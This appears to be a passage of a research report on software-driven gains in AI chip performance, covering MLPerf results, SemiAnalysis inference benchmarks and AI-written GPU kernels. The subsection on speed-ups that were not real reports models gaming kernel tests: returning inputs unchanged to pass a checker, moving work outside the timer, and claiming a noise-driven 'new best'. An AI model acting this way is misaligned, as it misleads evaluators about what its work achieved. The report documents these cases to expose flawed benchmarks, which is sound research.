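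The new DeepSeek-V3 pretraining test, which MLCommons added in Training v6.0, shows how large this cost is. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* lists times for both Blackwell chips at several cluster sizes, and the November results are from NVIDIA and Hardwareluxx:

| Chip and round | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, June 2026 | 512 | 27.6 | 236 |
| GB200, June 2026 | 2,048 | 7.84 | 268 |
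| GB200, June 2026 | 8,192 | 3.34 | 456 |
| GB300, June 2026 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| GB300, June 2026 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| GB300, June 2026 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| GB300, November 2026 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| GB300, November 2026 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 209 |
| GB300, November 2026 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |

In June, the same test used 46% more GPU-hours on 8,192 GB300s than on 2,048. Larger clusters communicate more, and they often train with larger batches, which can need more data to reach the same target. Comparing the best GB300 time in each round gives a gain of 1.46x, but the gain was 1.32x with 8,192 GPUs in both rounds. That figure may also include differences in the network or cluster, because many companies submit results for the same chip.

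Other comparisons cover shorter periods because the tests in the suite change. Training v5.1 had seven tests, and only three of them were still in v6.1 a year later: Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B and the image generator FLUX.1. v5.1 had itself replaced BERT and an older image generator (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*, 2025). MLCommons swaps tests to match current AI work, so no large language model has stayed in the training suite for the whole life of a chip.

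New rules can also raise scores. In Inference v6.0, MLCommons (2026) added an interactive DeepSeek-R1 scenario that permits speculative decoding. NVIDIA's entry drafted up to three tokens at a time with multi-token prediction and ran prefill and decode on separate chips. Anyone who later compares this scenario with an older one would count the effect of the rule change as a software gain. The 2.77-fold gain in the server scenario avoids this problem because NVIDIA attributes it to other changes.

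The effect of number formats on MLPerf results was hard to separate from other gains until Training v6.0, the first round whose results stated the precision each entrant used. Hardwareluxx reports that MLCommons will require this disclosure in future rounds.

### What produced the largest gains

NVIDIA credits the GB300's 2.77-fold gain on DeepSeek-R1 to two changes. Engineers wrote faster kernels and fused several into one, so the GPU launches fewer of them. They also balanced the prompts better among GPUs. In this setup each GPU computes attention for its own share of the users, so if one GPU receives too many long prompts, the others wait for it. NVFP4 does not explain the gain, because NVIDIA already used it in its DeepSeek-R1 entries in September 2025.

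The 2.77-fold gain in server throughput is the product of a 1.68-fold rise in offline throughput and a 1.65-fold gain from losing less to limits on response time. In September 2025, a GB300 produced 2,907 tokens per second in the server scenario and 5,842 offline, so the limits halved its throughput. By April 2026 the figures were 8,064 and 9,821, and the limits reduced throughput by only 18%. If offline throughput is roughly the ceiling, closing the remaining gap would raise server throughput by only another factor of 1.22. Llama 3.1 405B already reaches 96% of its offline throughput in the server scenario.

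Nebius, a cloud company, achieved the 2.77-fold gain on a single rack. In the same round and scenario, NVIDIA's own four-rack system produced about 5,400 tokens per second per GPU, 1.86 times the debut figure. The gain on the same chip and test therefore depended on who configured the system and how large it was.

For training, NVIDIA has published the gain from individual techniques in two rounds, which are almost four years apart:

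| Technique | Test | End-to-end gain |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 multiplication and attention kernels | BERT, H100 | 37% |
| Removing points where the GPU waits for the CPU | Mask R-CNN (object detection), 32 H100s | 25 to 30% |
| Kernel fusion and recording the whole step in advance | GPT-OSS 20B, Blackwell | 93% |
| The same | DeepSeek-V3, Blackwell | Over 8% |
| Overlapping the experts' traffic with arithmetic | DeepSeek-V3, Blackwell | 8% |
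| Faster routing of tokens to experts | DeepSeek-V3, Blackwell | 5% |
| Balancing the pipeline stages | DeepSeek-V3, Blackwell | 4% |

The four DeepSeek-V3 gains multiply to about 1.27. NVIDIA reports that a GB300's training speed on this model rose from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s in the three months to June 2026, also a factor of 1.27. NVIDIA lists one more change, an attention kernel with FP8 inputs, without giving its gain. Either this kernel added little or some of the gains overlap. The new speed is 33% of the chip's FP8 peak, up from 26%.

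Much of this work removes the CPU from the training step. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of tokens each expert receives is not known in advance, so the GPU used to wait while the CPU worked out the sizes of the next operations. NVIDIA wrote kernels that read those sizes from GPU memory, which let the software record an entire training step and launch it at once. GPT-OSS 20B gained far more than DeepSeek-V3, probably because it is much smaller, so its kernels finish sooner and the delays between them take up more of each step.

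Waiting for the CPU matters more on faster chips. In 2022, removing these waits sped up Mask R-CNN by 25 to 30% on the H100 but made little difference on the A100, where kernels took longer to run. Part of each chip's software gain therefore comes from fixing losses that appeared only because the chip was new and fast.

Some of the work was unrelated to GPU kernels. In RetinaNet, another object-detection model, the CPU was slow to calculate the accuracy score that decides when the test ends. Faster scoring code made the largest entry about 60% faster on 160 servers and let NVIDIA use 256 servers, which cut the time by another 30%. NVIDIA attributes the combined 2.3-fold gain to the scoring code, although part of it came from the added servers. Someone training a model outside the benchmark would gain much less because they evaluate it less often.

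### Whether software doubles a chip's throughput

NVIDIA has said that software typically makes a product 2 to 2.5 times as fast over its life. The A100's 2.5-fold gain fits that range, but it was the largest among eight tasks, and the typical task gained less. The H100's results on large-model training support the claim less well. At 27% a year, GPT-3 training would take about three years to double in speed and almost four to become 2.5 times as fast. By 2024 the H100 had reached about 900 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 45% of its FP8 peak. Using a different setup, Patel and Nishball measured a somewhat faster improvement of 34% in FP8 during 2024.

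The GB300's throughput rose more than 2.5-fold on one inference test within seven months of its MLPerf debut. That test ran a large mixture-of-experts model on a new rack with strict response times, a combination for which software was still immature. On the older, dense Llama 3.1 405B, the chip's throughput rose 1.52-fold in the server scenario and 1.21-fold offline. NVIDIA's claim is therefore plausible for a chip's best tasks and may even be too low for new kinds of model, but MLPerf results don't establish a gain of that size for the average task.

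Some evidence suggests that gains are largest early in a chip's life. The GB300's best inference gain was 2.77-fold in its first seven months, or about 16% a month, and at most 1.6-fold in the next five and a half, or about 9% a month. DeepSeek-V3 training throughput rose by about 8% a month in the three months before June 2026 and 6% a month in the five months after. Neither series compares like with like throughout, because only the June-to-November training figure compares two MLPerf rounds, and NVIDIA's 1.6 may come from a different test from the 2.77. Patel and Nishball found that Llama 3 8B trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than five months earlier, which also suggests that gains slow over time.

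The pace seems to depend more on how long engineers have worked on a particular model and chip together than on the chip's age. The GB300 had been in MLPerf for nine months when the DeepSeek-V3 test appeared, and it still gained a third in the following five months. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, an older task, took 0.40 minutes on 512 GB300s in both November 2025 and June 2026. That test lasts only 24 seconds, so start-up time may hide a small gain, but there is no sign of a large one.

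A weak first entry also makes later gains look bigger. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) compares the GB300 with NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, on Kimi K3, a large open model, in MLPerf Endpoints, a new suite for agents. The 48 GB300s produced 2,210 tokens per second, or 46 each. In a provisional result, 32 Vera Rubin GPUs produced 41,414, or 1,294 each, at a similar speed per user. That 28-fold difference per GPU is far more than the 2.5 to 3.7-fold that NVIDIA claims for the new chip in Inference v6.1, so the GB300 was probably running far below its potential. If its software for Kimi K3 improves, the next round could show a very large software gain that mostly reflects the weak first result.

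### "Up to" figures and the vendors' interest

An "up to" figure is the largest gain among several tests, and it usually comes from the test whose software was worst at the start. In the GB300's first seven months in inference, the largest gain was 2.77-fold and the median of the four published tests was 1.60-fold. Compounded over a year, the median would be about 2.2-fold and the largest 5.7-fold. The full results behind the table's other "up to" figures are missing, so their medians are unknown. Multiplying the largest gains from successive rounds can overstate the improvement further. Multiplying 2.77 by 1.6 would suggest that the GB300 became 4.4 times as fast in a year, but this is true only if both gains came from the same test.

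Vendors choose which chips and tasks to enter and write most of the public analysis, so the comparisons in their blog posts are selective. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios in Inference v6.0, and that each presented the numbers that suited it. NVIDIA publicized the gains on DeepSeek-R1, but readers can find the unchanged fine-tuning time only by comparing the tables from two rounds.

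The entrants also write the accounts that accompany their results. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) collects these accounts, and the one from the server maker ASUS calls the Llama 2 training test an "inference task". Peer review covers the measured results, and anyone can check NVIDIA's because the company publishes the software it used. Peer review does not cover the reruns that vendors make afterwards. NVIDIA (2026) reports faster times for Vera Rubin on three training tests after the November round closed, and labels them unverified.

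Continued gains on an older chip reassure customers who already own it, but they also shrink the advantage of the new chip that the vendor wants to sell. In Training v6.1, NVIDIA measured Vera Rubin's lead of up to 2-fold against a GB300 system that it describes as highly optimized. The GB300 still improved by a third, despite NVIDIA's interest in a flattering comparison. Once engineers turn to the newer chip, the older one may no longer appear in the results, and its apparent lifetime gain then depends on when the entries stopped.

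Some chips lack the repeated MLPerf results needed to measure software gains. taekim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google entered its sixth-generation TPU in Inference v5.0 but no TPU in the next two rounds, and that AMD had not yet submitted a result for DeepSeek-R1. In Training v6.1, 8,192 of Google's newest TPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 1.70 minutes, compared with 1.53 minutes for the same number of GB300s. Measuring software gains on that TPU will require Google to enter it again.

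## Daily benchmarks of inference software on fixed hardware

MLPerf rounds are months apart, so they rarely show when a software gain arrived or which change produced it. SemiAnalysis covers the time between rounds with its open benchmark, InferenceX, rerunning the same models on the same chips as new versions of the inference software come out.

### How InferenceX works

SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark in October 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. According to NVIDIA, the first version ran automated tests that produced new results each day for three inference programs: the open community projects vLLM and SGLang, and NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM. According to AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, the tests vary the number of simultaneous requests, the lengths of prompts and answers, the number format, speculative decoding, the inference program and the layout of the chips. A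 common test uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. According to SemiAnalysis' results page for one model, *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks*, the figures come from public, reproducible runs.

Each setting gives one point on a graph of throughput per GPU against interactivity. SemiAnalysis draws a curve through the points that no other setting beats on both measures, and the curve falls steeply. In one example, increasing each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Better software raises the curve, sometimes only along part of its length.

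The recipes mostly follow those that vLLM and SGLang publish for users, so the results should be close to what a customer would get. NVIDIA supplies hardware, and engineers from both NVIDIA and AMD help tune the configurations. Some older results are not comparable with newer ones. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) warn in *InferenceX v2* that runs on two older AMD chips before about January 2026 used private builds of the software.

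Because the speed-up from speculative decoding depends on the text, Huawei publishes only the time per decoding step on its Ascend chips. Customers then calculate their speed from that time and the number of tokens each step yields on their own text.

### Keeping the batch full

Decode throughput depends on how many users share each read of the weights, so most serving methods try to keep a large batch on the chip.

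Early inference programs formed a batch, ran it until the longest answer was complete, and then started another. If four answers need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, the batch runs for 1,000 steps and has room for 4,000 tokens but produces only 1,600, so 60% of its capacity is unused. With continuous batching, which vLLM and SGLang both use, the software replaces finished requests with waiting ones after every step. This keeps the batch nearly full if enough requests are waiting.

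The batch also has to fit in memory. Older programs reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each user's KV cache, large enough for the longest conversation the service allowed. The H100 that holds a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8 has 10 GB left for caches. If caches average 0.3 GB but the program reserves 1.2 GB for each, only eight users fit instead of about 32. vLLM introduced paged storage, which divides the memory into small blocks that each hold the keys and values of a few tokens. A table records which blocks belong to which user. A cache grows one block at a time, so it wastes only the unfilled part of its last block. Prompts that begin with the same text can share the blocks for it, so the chip processes that text only once.

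### Separate chips for prefill and decode

A chip that handles both prefill and decode has to interrupt decode whenever a new prompt arrives. On the H100 in the example, the arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 0.57 seconds, as long as 27 decoding steps. Software can cut the prompt into chunks and run decoding steps between them, but prefill still slows decoding for other users.

Large services therefore often use separated prefill, in which some GPUs only process prompts and others only generate answers. Engineers can then choose the batch size and the kind of parallelism separately for each group. But the prefill GPUs have to send every user's KV cache to the decode GPUs, and some GPUs sit idle if the ratio between the groups doesn't match the traffic.

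Patel and colleagues found that separating prefill from decode on DeepSeek-R1 produced more tokens per GPU at almost all interactivity levels. On AMD's MI355X, however, it helped only with large batches. They attribute this to poorly optimized kernels.

### Spreading experts over many chips

Wide expert parallelism spreads a mixture-of-experts model over more chips than are needed to store it. Suppose each GPU serves 128 users of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which sends each token to 6 of a layer's 384 experts. With eight GPUs, each step processes 1,024 tokens, and an expert receives 16 of them on average. With 64 GPUs, a step processes 8,192 tokens and an expert receives 128, which lets matrix kernels run much more efficiently. Each GPU also reads only about 12 GB of expert weights per step instead of 100 GB, which takes a B200 1.6 milliseconds instead of 12.5.

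Spreading the experts across chips also increases the traffic between them, so it helps mainly where the connections are fast. NVLink joins 72 GPUs in a GB200 or GB300 rack but only eight in a B200 server. Patel and colleagues found that, at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200, although both are Blackwell GPUs. At 130 tokens per second per user, the rack had almost no advantage, because the batches were small enough to run on eight GPUs.

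### DeepSeek-V4-Pro from day 0 to day 43

DeepSeek released V4-Pro in late April 2026. SemiAnalysis began testing it immediately with whatever open software could run it, however slowly. The model's compressed attention, its FP4 experts and its new connections between layers all needed new kernels. Shan and colleagues tracked the results until 6 June:

| Chip and program | Period | Gain in throughput | Main changes |
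|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X, SGLang | 25 April to 27 May | Over 100-fold | Dedicated kernels in place of generic PyTorch code, FP4 weights |
| B300, SGLang | Less than a week | About 3-fold | One grouped FP4 kernel for the experts, different expert layout |
| B200, vLLM | Day 0 to 5 June | About 1.7-fold at 50 tokens per second per user | Grouped expert kernel, wider expert parallelism, FP4 weights, better scheduling |
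| GB300, SGLang | 7 May to 2 June | No figure | New decode layout |

The MI355X's hundredfold gain started from software that barely worked, with each user receiving one or two tokens per second on day 0. The chip could run the model only in FP8, and SGLang used generic PyTorch code for operations that had no working AMD kernel. The first update after day 0 brought the largest percentage gain. FP4 weights for the experts followed a few days later, and then a kernel for the new connections, which the model uses in every layer. The MI355X overtook NVIDIA's older H200 only after these updates, and only at lower interactivity. On 19 May, AMD's engineers replaced the remaining generic code, and the tests went up to 1,024 simultaneous requests. Shan and colleagues say the gain took 26 days, but their chart compares builds released 32 days apart.

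On NVIDIA's chips, vLLM and SGLang ran V4-Pro from the start, but TensorRT-LLM did not. One of its kernels was written for token vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size used in V4-Flash, while V4-Pro's have 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers removed the error message without adapting the kernel. For more than a week afterward, TensorRT-LLM corrupted V4-Pro's vectors and generated invalid text unless the user turned the kernel off. A benchmark that only counted tokens would not have detected the problem. SemiAnalysis wrote the fix.

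The B300's threefold gain came partly from replacing separate kernels for each expert with one that handles all of them. DeepSeek's own version of this combined kernel gained at most 1.73-fold over strong alternatives, so the B300 probably started from a weak baseline. Some of the B300's gain also came from spreading the experts over four GPUs instead of eight.

Shan and colleagues found that the B200's throughput rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt of electricity supplied to the data centre. They allot about 2.17 kilowatts to each GPU, including overheads such as cooling, so throughput per GPU rose from about 650 to about 1,090 tokens per second. Because the power per GPU is fixed, the entire 1.7-fold gain came from software.

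The cause of the GB300's gain is less clear. Shan and colleagues attribute the largest improvement to a new FP4 expert kernel, but also say that the gains came entirely from a new decode layout. The old layout spread the experts over eight GPUs and used one or two groups of prefill GPUs for each decode group. The new one spread them over 16 GPUs, used four to twelve prefill groups, and raised the maximum number of simultaneous requests from 16,384 to 21,504. The newer version also adds multi-token prediction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layout.

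### Later results with coding agents

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis introduced AgentX, a test based on long coding sessions. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the test replays sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis removed the text but kept the request lengths, timing and pattern of repeated text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the median request in runs with V4-Pro had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. An agent resends the whole conversation at every turn, so a good server can reuse stored KV caches for more than 95% of the input.

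Throughput in these sessions depends heavily on where the server keeps old caches and when it processes new prompts. Developers measured the effects of individual changes, mostly on AgentX traffic:

| Change | Program | Gain in output throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing decode steps between chunks of long prompts | SGLang, V4-Pro | 141% |
| Moving old caches to the CPU's memory instead of recomputing them | vLLM, V4 | 82% |
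| Using one compiled kernel for prompts of all lengths | SGLang | 27% |
| Looking up stored caches in batches | Dynamo, which routes requests among servers | 22% |
| Choosing a faster kernel for sparse attention | vLLM on AMD chips | 5% |

The table includes only one faster attention kernel, and it brought the smallest gain. Each gain is measured against its own baseline, so multiplying them would not give the total improvement. Some changes also have drawbacks. The one that brought the 141% gain lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Quilici and colleagues say that a wait of more than 5 to 10 seconds stretches the definition of an interactive service.

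Other changes fixed bugs. AMD's own program, ATOM, used to discard more than nine in ten of the stored caches it found for repeated text, because it had not kept a small part of the data it needed to resume. Fixing this raised the share of input it reused from 5.6% to 96.45%. In a test of long shared prompts with prefill run separately, SGLang gave only 2 correct answers out of 128, because it had written parts of the cache to the wrong places. After a fix, all 128 were correct.

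These updates can quickly change how chips compare. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the MI355X with SGLang matched the B200 with vLLM in performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, when changes to vLLM put the B200 ahead.

Earlier problems recur when new models are released. vLLM could run Kimi K3 on the MI355X with short prompts on the day of the model's release, but it was unusable for long sessions in the first week. The B200 also performed badly, because the 2.8-trillion-parameter model does not fit on one eight-GPU B200 server and vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with pipeline parallelism until recently.

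Two later results improved the speed for a single user. One came from TileRT, an inference program that handles only decode. It compiles all of decoding into one kernel that stays on the GPU, which avoids the delay of launching thousands of small ones. One GPU selects the tokens for sparse attention and the other seven compute the attention. On eight B200s running GLM-5 in FP8, with prompts of 8,000 tokens, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second for one user, 1.9 times the 181 that conventional software had reached on a GB300 rack. However, its total throughput was only 160 tokens per second per GPU, and it could serve only one request at a time. The GB300 rack delivered about 240 per GPU at 154 tokens per second per user. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use TileRT for premium high-speed services.

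EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that the speed of one agent on a GB300 rack rose from 596 to 848 tokens per second in about a month, a 1.42-fold gain. This gain, too, is in the speed of one session, not the rack's total throughput.

### Catching up and raising the best

Some of these gains brought a chip up to performance that engineers already knew how to reach, while others raised the best performance the chip had ever achieved. Estimates of effective compute need to distinguish between the two. A new model usually needs new kernels, so engineers have to catch up again with each release, and multiplying the gains from successive models would greatly overstate progress.

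Results on an established model show roughly how fast the best performance rises. From October 2025 to February 2026, Patel and colleagues tracked DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. The H200's throughput with TensorRT-LLM did not change in those four months, because it was already close to the theoretical limit for that test. The B200's throughput with SGLang doubled at some interactivity levels over the same period. The GB200's maximum throughput rose by 20% in a little over a month. The MI355X's throughput nearly doubled in less than two months, but AMD's software was less mature, so much of that gain was probably catching up.

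If mature software improves no faster than the B200's doubling in four months, that rate gives a rough upper limit on how much of the V4-Pro gains came from raising the best performance rather than catching up. Measured in doublings, the MI355X's hundredfold gain is 6.6, the B300's threefold gain is 1.6 and the B200's 1.7-fold gain is 0.77. Raising the best performance would account for at most about 4% of the MI355X's gain, 4% of the B300's and 46% of the B200's.

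Even 46% is probably too high for the B200. DeepSeek published its expert kernel with the model, so some engineers already knew how to reach part of the later speed. The B200's doubling on DeepSeek-R1 may also have included some catching up. On this evidence, most of the six-week record for V4-Pro reflects the time open software took to support a new model well, and it gives little evidence that maximum total throughput rose. TileRT, by contrast, nearly doubled the highest recorded single-user speed for its model, though it lowered total throughput.

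Modeling the hardware is another way to estimate how much throughput better software could still add. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by memory and communication as well as peak arithmetic. The resulting index from the research organization Epoch AI estimates how many agent requests a chip could serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput on Kimi K3. If the calculation is right, better software could at most double the GB300's throughput on this model, and some of that gain would again come from software catching up with a new model.

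### Figures from production services

In March 2025, DeepSeek published a day's figures for its own service, which ran its V3 and R1 models on servers with eight H800s each. The service ran prefill and decoding on separate servers and used wide expert parallelism. On average, a prefill server processed about 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached tokens, and a decode server generated about 14,800. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

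DeepSeek's decode figure works out at 1,850 tokens per second per GPU, but it leaves out the GPUs that process the prompts. DeepSeek generated 168 billion tokens that day on an average of about 227 servers, which is about 1,070 tokens per second for each GPU, or 42% less. Patel and colleagues also divide output tokens by the number of decode GPUs alone when they test separated prefill, so their output figures are comparable with DeepSeek's 1,850 but not with the 1,070.

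The open benchmark usually counts input tokens too. DeepSeek's service received 608 billion input tokens that day, 342 billion of which were already cached. Excluding the cached tokens, each GPU processed about 2,770 input and output tokens per second, compared with about 5,900 in the InferenceX example above at a similar speed per user. The InferenceX result probably comes from a newer chip and a different model, so the gap does not mean that the open software is better than DeepSeek's.

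Small operators can fall well short of a large service. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a call-centre consultancy that rented a server to run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for its coding agents. At full load, the server generated about 213 tokens per second, or 53 per GPU. The agents resent about 1,000 old tokens for every new one, so the server could process about 20 billion tokens a day, or 58,000 per second per GPU. SGLang's developers reported a similar rate on AgentX traffic, where a caching change raised throughput from 47,771 to 53,004 tokens per second per GPU, with 92.4% of input tokens in the cache.

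Renting the server cost $441 a day, while DeepSeek's own service would have charged $184 to $223 for the same work. DeepSeek's prices may not match its costs, but the difference suggests that it gets considerably more work out of its chips than this customer did. A large service can combine requests from many users into bigger batches than a single company with four GPUs can.

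## Tests of AI systems that write and tune GPU code

Few engineers know a chip well enough to write the fastest kernels for it, which is one reason software for new chips and models takes time to mature. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimates in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that a leading AI company spends about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each new model architecture. If AI systems could do the same work, chips would spend less time running poor software. But to raise a chip's record throughput, AI-written kernels would have to beat those experts have already tuned.

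### How the tests work

Each test starts from a reference program, usually in PyTorch, that defines what the kernel must compute. A checker runs the reference and the new kernel on the same inputs and compares the outputs. It allows a small difference, because doing the same arithmetic in another order changes the rounding. A timer then measures the speed-up:

speed-up = running time of the reference ÷ running time of the new kernel

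Most tests average speed-ups with a geometric mean, so a kernel that is twice as fast on one task and half as fast on another scores 1.

Many systems also have a search loop, which returns the results to the AI model so that it can revise its code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop in AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The software draws earlier programs from a database, a language model proposes changes to them, and the evaluator compiles and scores the results. The best correct programs go back into the database. Selection also favours variety, for example in code length, which keeps the search from settling too early on one approach.

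### KernelBench and METR's study

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 PyTorch tasks, made up of 100 single operations, such as softmax, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete models, mostly older designs. Its main score is the percentage of tasks for which an AI system writes a correct kernel whose speed-up exceeds a chosen threshold.

METR ran a modified version on one H100. It removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. For each task, METR's software ran eight attempts at a time, up to 300 in total. Whenever one finished, the software started a new attempt from an earlier attempt or the reference program, chosen partly by speed-up.

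In the original KernelBench tests, the best results across all the models averaged a speed-up of 1.05x. METR's best results with three of the same models averaged 1.81x. OpenAI's newer o3-mini reached 1.81x by itself, and the best results from all the models METR tested averaged 2.01x. METR credits most of the improvement over the original to its search loop and better prompts. It also spent up to $35 per agent on a task, compared with about $1 in the original. At those prices, optimizing a PyTorch model with o3-mini pays for itself if the model will run on an H100 for more than about 27 hours.

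METR counted the speed-up as 1 whenever no attempt beat the reference, so its averages cannot fall below 1. The reference programs were plain PyTorch, very different from the code a large AI company runs. METR's agents failed when asked to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints. METR concluded that the agents could help small research groups but were not close to improving the best kernels, and employees at leading AI companies agreed.

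Systems from 2026 show similar gains over PyTorch. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, 2026) optimized kernels inside four real models on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer. With 50 attempts per kernel, 14 kernels ran faster than in PyTorch's default mode, which runs one operation at a time. The reported speed-ups range from 1.52x for a pooling operation to 2.83x for a softmax. These figures are for single kernels, so the full models gained less.

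### Speed-ups that were not real

A search loop keeps whatever scores highest, including kernels that exploit a flaw in the test. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always identical to the input. When the input had the shape used in the test, the kernel returned it without doing any work. It passed the checker with a 374x speed-up.

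Some tasks allow such shortcuts. The mean of a softmax depends only on how many numbers go in, so a kernel can return a constant. METR removed these tasks. It also discarded one suspiciously fast kernel that had probably requested an empty block of memory and received the block where the reference program had just stored the correct answer.

Other exploits target the timer. According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model moved the calculation in a training-speed test into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timed call only had to look up the result. Anthropic excluded such trials and had people check the highest scores.

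Noise can also produce a false gain. In another case from the same system card, the model finished optimizing a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code. Its notes recorded a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but listed one run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, a 1.4% improvement that came from luck. Other errors can be far larger. The reference list of *CUDA Agent* (2026), which describes a model trained to write kernels, includes a complaint that a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was actually three times slower.

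Later tests close many of these gaps. Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the inputs because very short runs are hard to time, so the ReLU task now takes about 7 milliseconds instead of 0.013. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and timed each kernel 128 times instead of 10. Zhang and colleagues run each kernel on four versions of the inputs: unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with the signs reversed. The ReLU shortcut fails when the signs are reversed.

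### A faster reference program

A legitimate kernel can still get an inflated score if the reference program is slow. By default, PyTorch multiplied KernelBench's 32-bit matrices on the chip's ordinary cores. One setting makes it use the Tensor Cores instead, which is up to eight times as fast but slightly less precise. An AI-written kernel that only called NVIDIA's standard library with this setting therefore appeared to be a large improvement.

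Zhang and colleagues turned the setting on for the reference and tested seven models on H200s. The average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The slow reference explains more of the drop than the shortcuts do:

| Tasks | Original test | After one correction | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (varied inputs) | 0.90 |
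| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (faster reference) | 0.85 |

These results are compatible with METR's. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one prompt and five tries, with no chance to time its code and revise it. Their average also includes kernels slower than the reference, which an engineer would discard in favor of PyTorch's version. GPT-5.5 beat the faster reference on 65% of the chains and 32% of the complete models.

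GPT-5.5's correct kernels also raised peak memory use in 28% of cases. On a chip that serves a large model, that memory would otherwise hold the KV caches of more users.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's own software

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and reported results from its own production software. The system found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made an important kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

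The two numbers are consistent if the kernel took about 5% of the training time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have made the run only about 6% faster. A 1% saving is still valuable at this scale because it frees the equivalent of 100 chips in a cluster of 10,000.

DeepMind also reported a speed-up of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention kernel on GPUs. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level compiler-generated instructions, which human engineers seldom touch because compilers already optimize them heavily. This suggests that even mature code could still be improved, but the figure is the best result for one kernel and is weak evidence of how much faster a complete model would run.

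Google's engineers had already worked on the code that AlphaEvolve improved, unlike the code in KernelBench. The gains were correspondingly smaller, at tens of percent instead of two-fold or more.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic runs the same optimization test on each new model it releases. The model receives a program that trains a small language model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

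Anthropic's system cards give the intermediate results:

| Model | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.9 |

The test appears not to use a GPU. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the task as optimizing a "CPU-only small language model training implementation" and reports a score of 2.993 for Opus 4, which matches the 3-fold figure in the later essay. The test therefore probably left out the main difficulties of a large training run, such as scheduling matrix units, fitting data into shared memory and communicating between chips.

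The size of the multiple depends mostly on how slow the starting program is. If two programs do the same arithmetic on the same processor and one is 52 times as fast, the slower one uses less than 2% of the processor's peak speed. Tuned training software has much less room to improve. DeepSeek-V3's training run reached about 22% of the peak for its mixture of number formats, so better software could have made it at most about 4.5 times as fast without changing the formats or the amount of arithmetic. Anthropic warns that the multiple "should not be read as a real-world training speedup".

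Anthropic considers the comparison between models, and with the human, more informative than the absolute figure. The test shows that AI models got much better at optimizing a well-defined program within a year. The 4-fold human result is harder to interpret, because the person stopped after a working day or less. On a separate kernel task, Anthropic estimates that a human would need one hour for a 4-fold speed-up, eight hours for 200-fold and 40 hours for 300-fold. Mythos Preview's best attempt reached 399-fold. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard supporting software and 427-fold with an experimental version, so the search loop and tools can matter as much as the model.

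### Kernels that experts had already tuned

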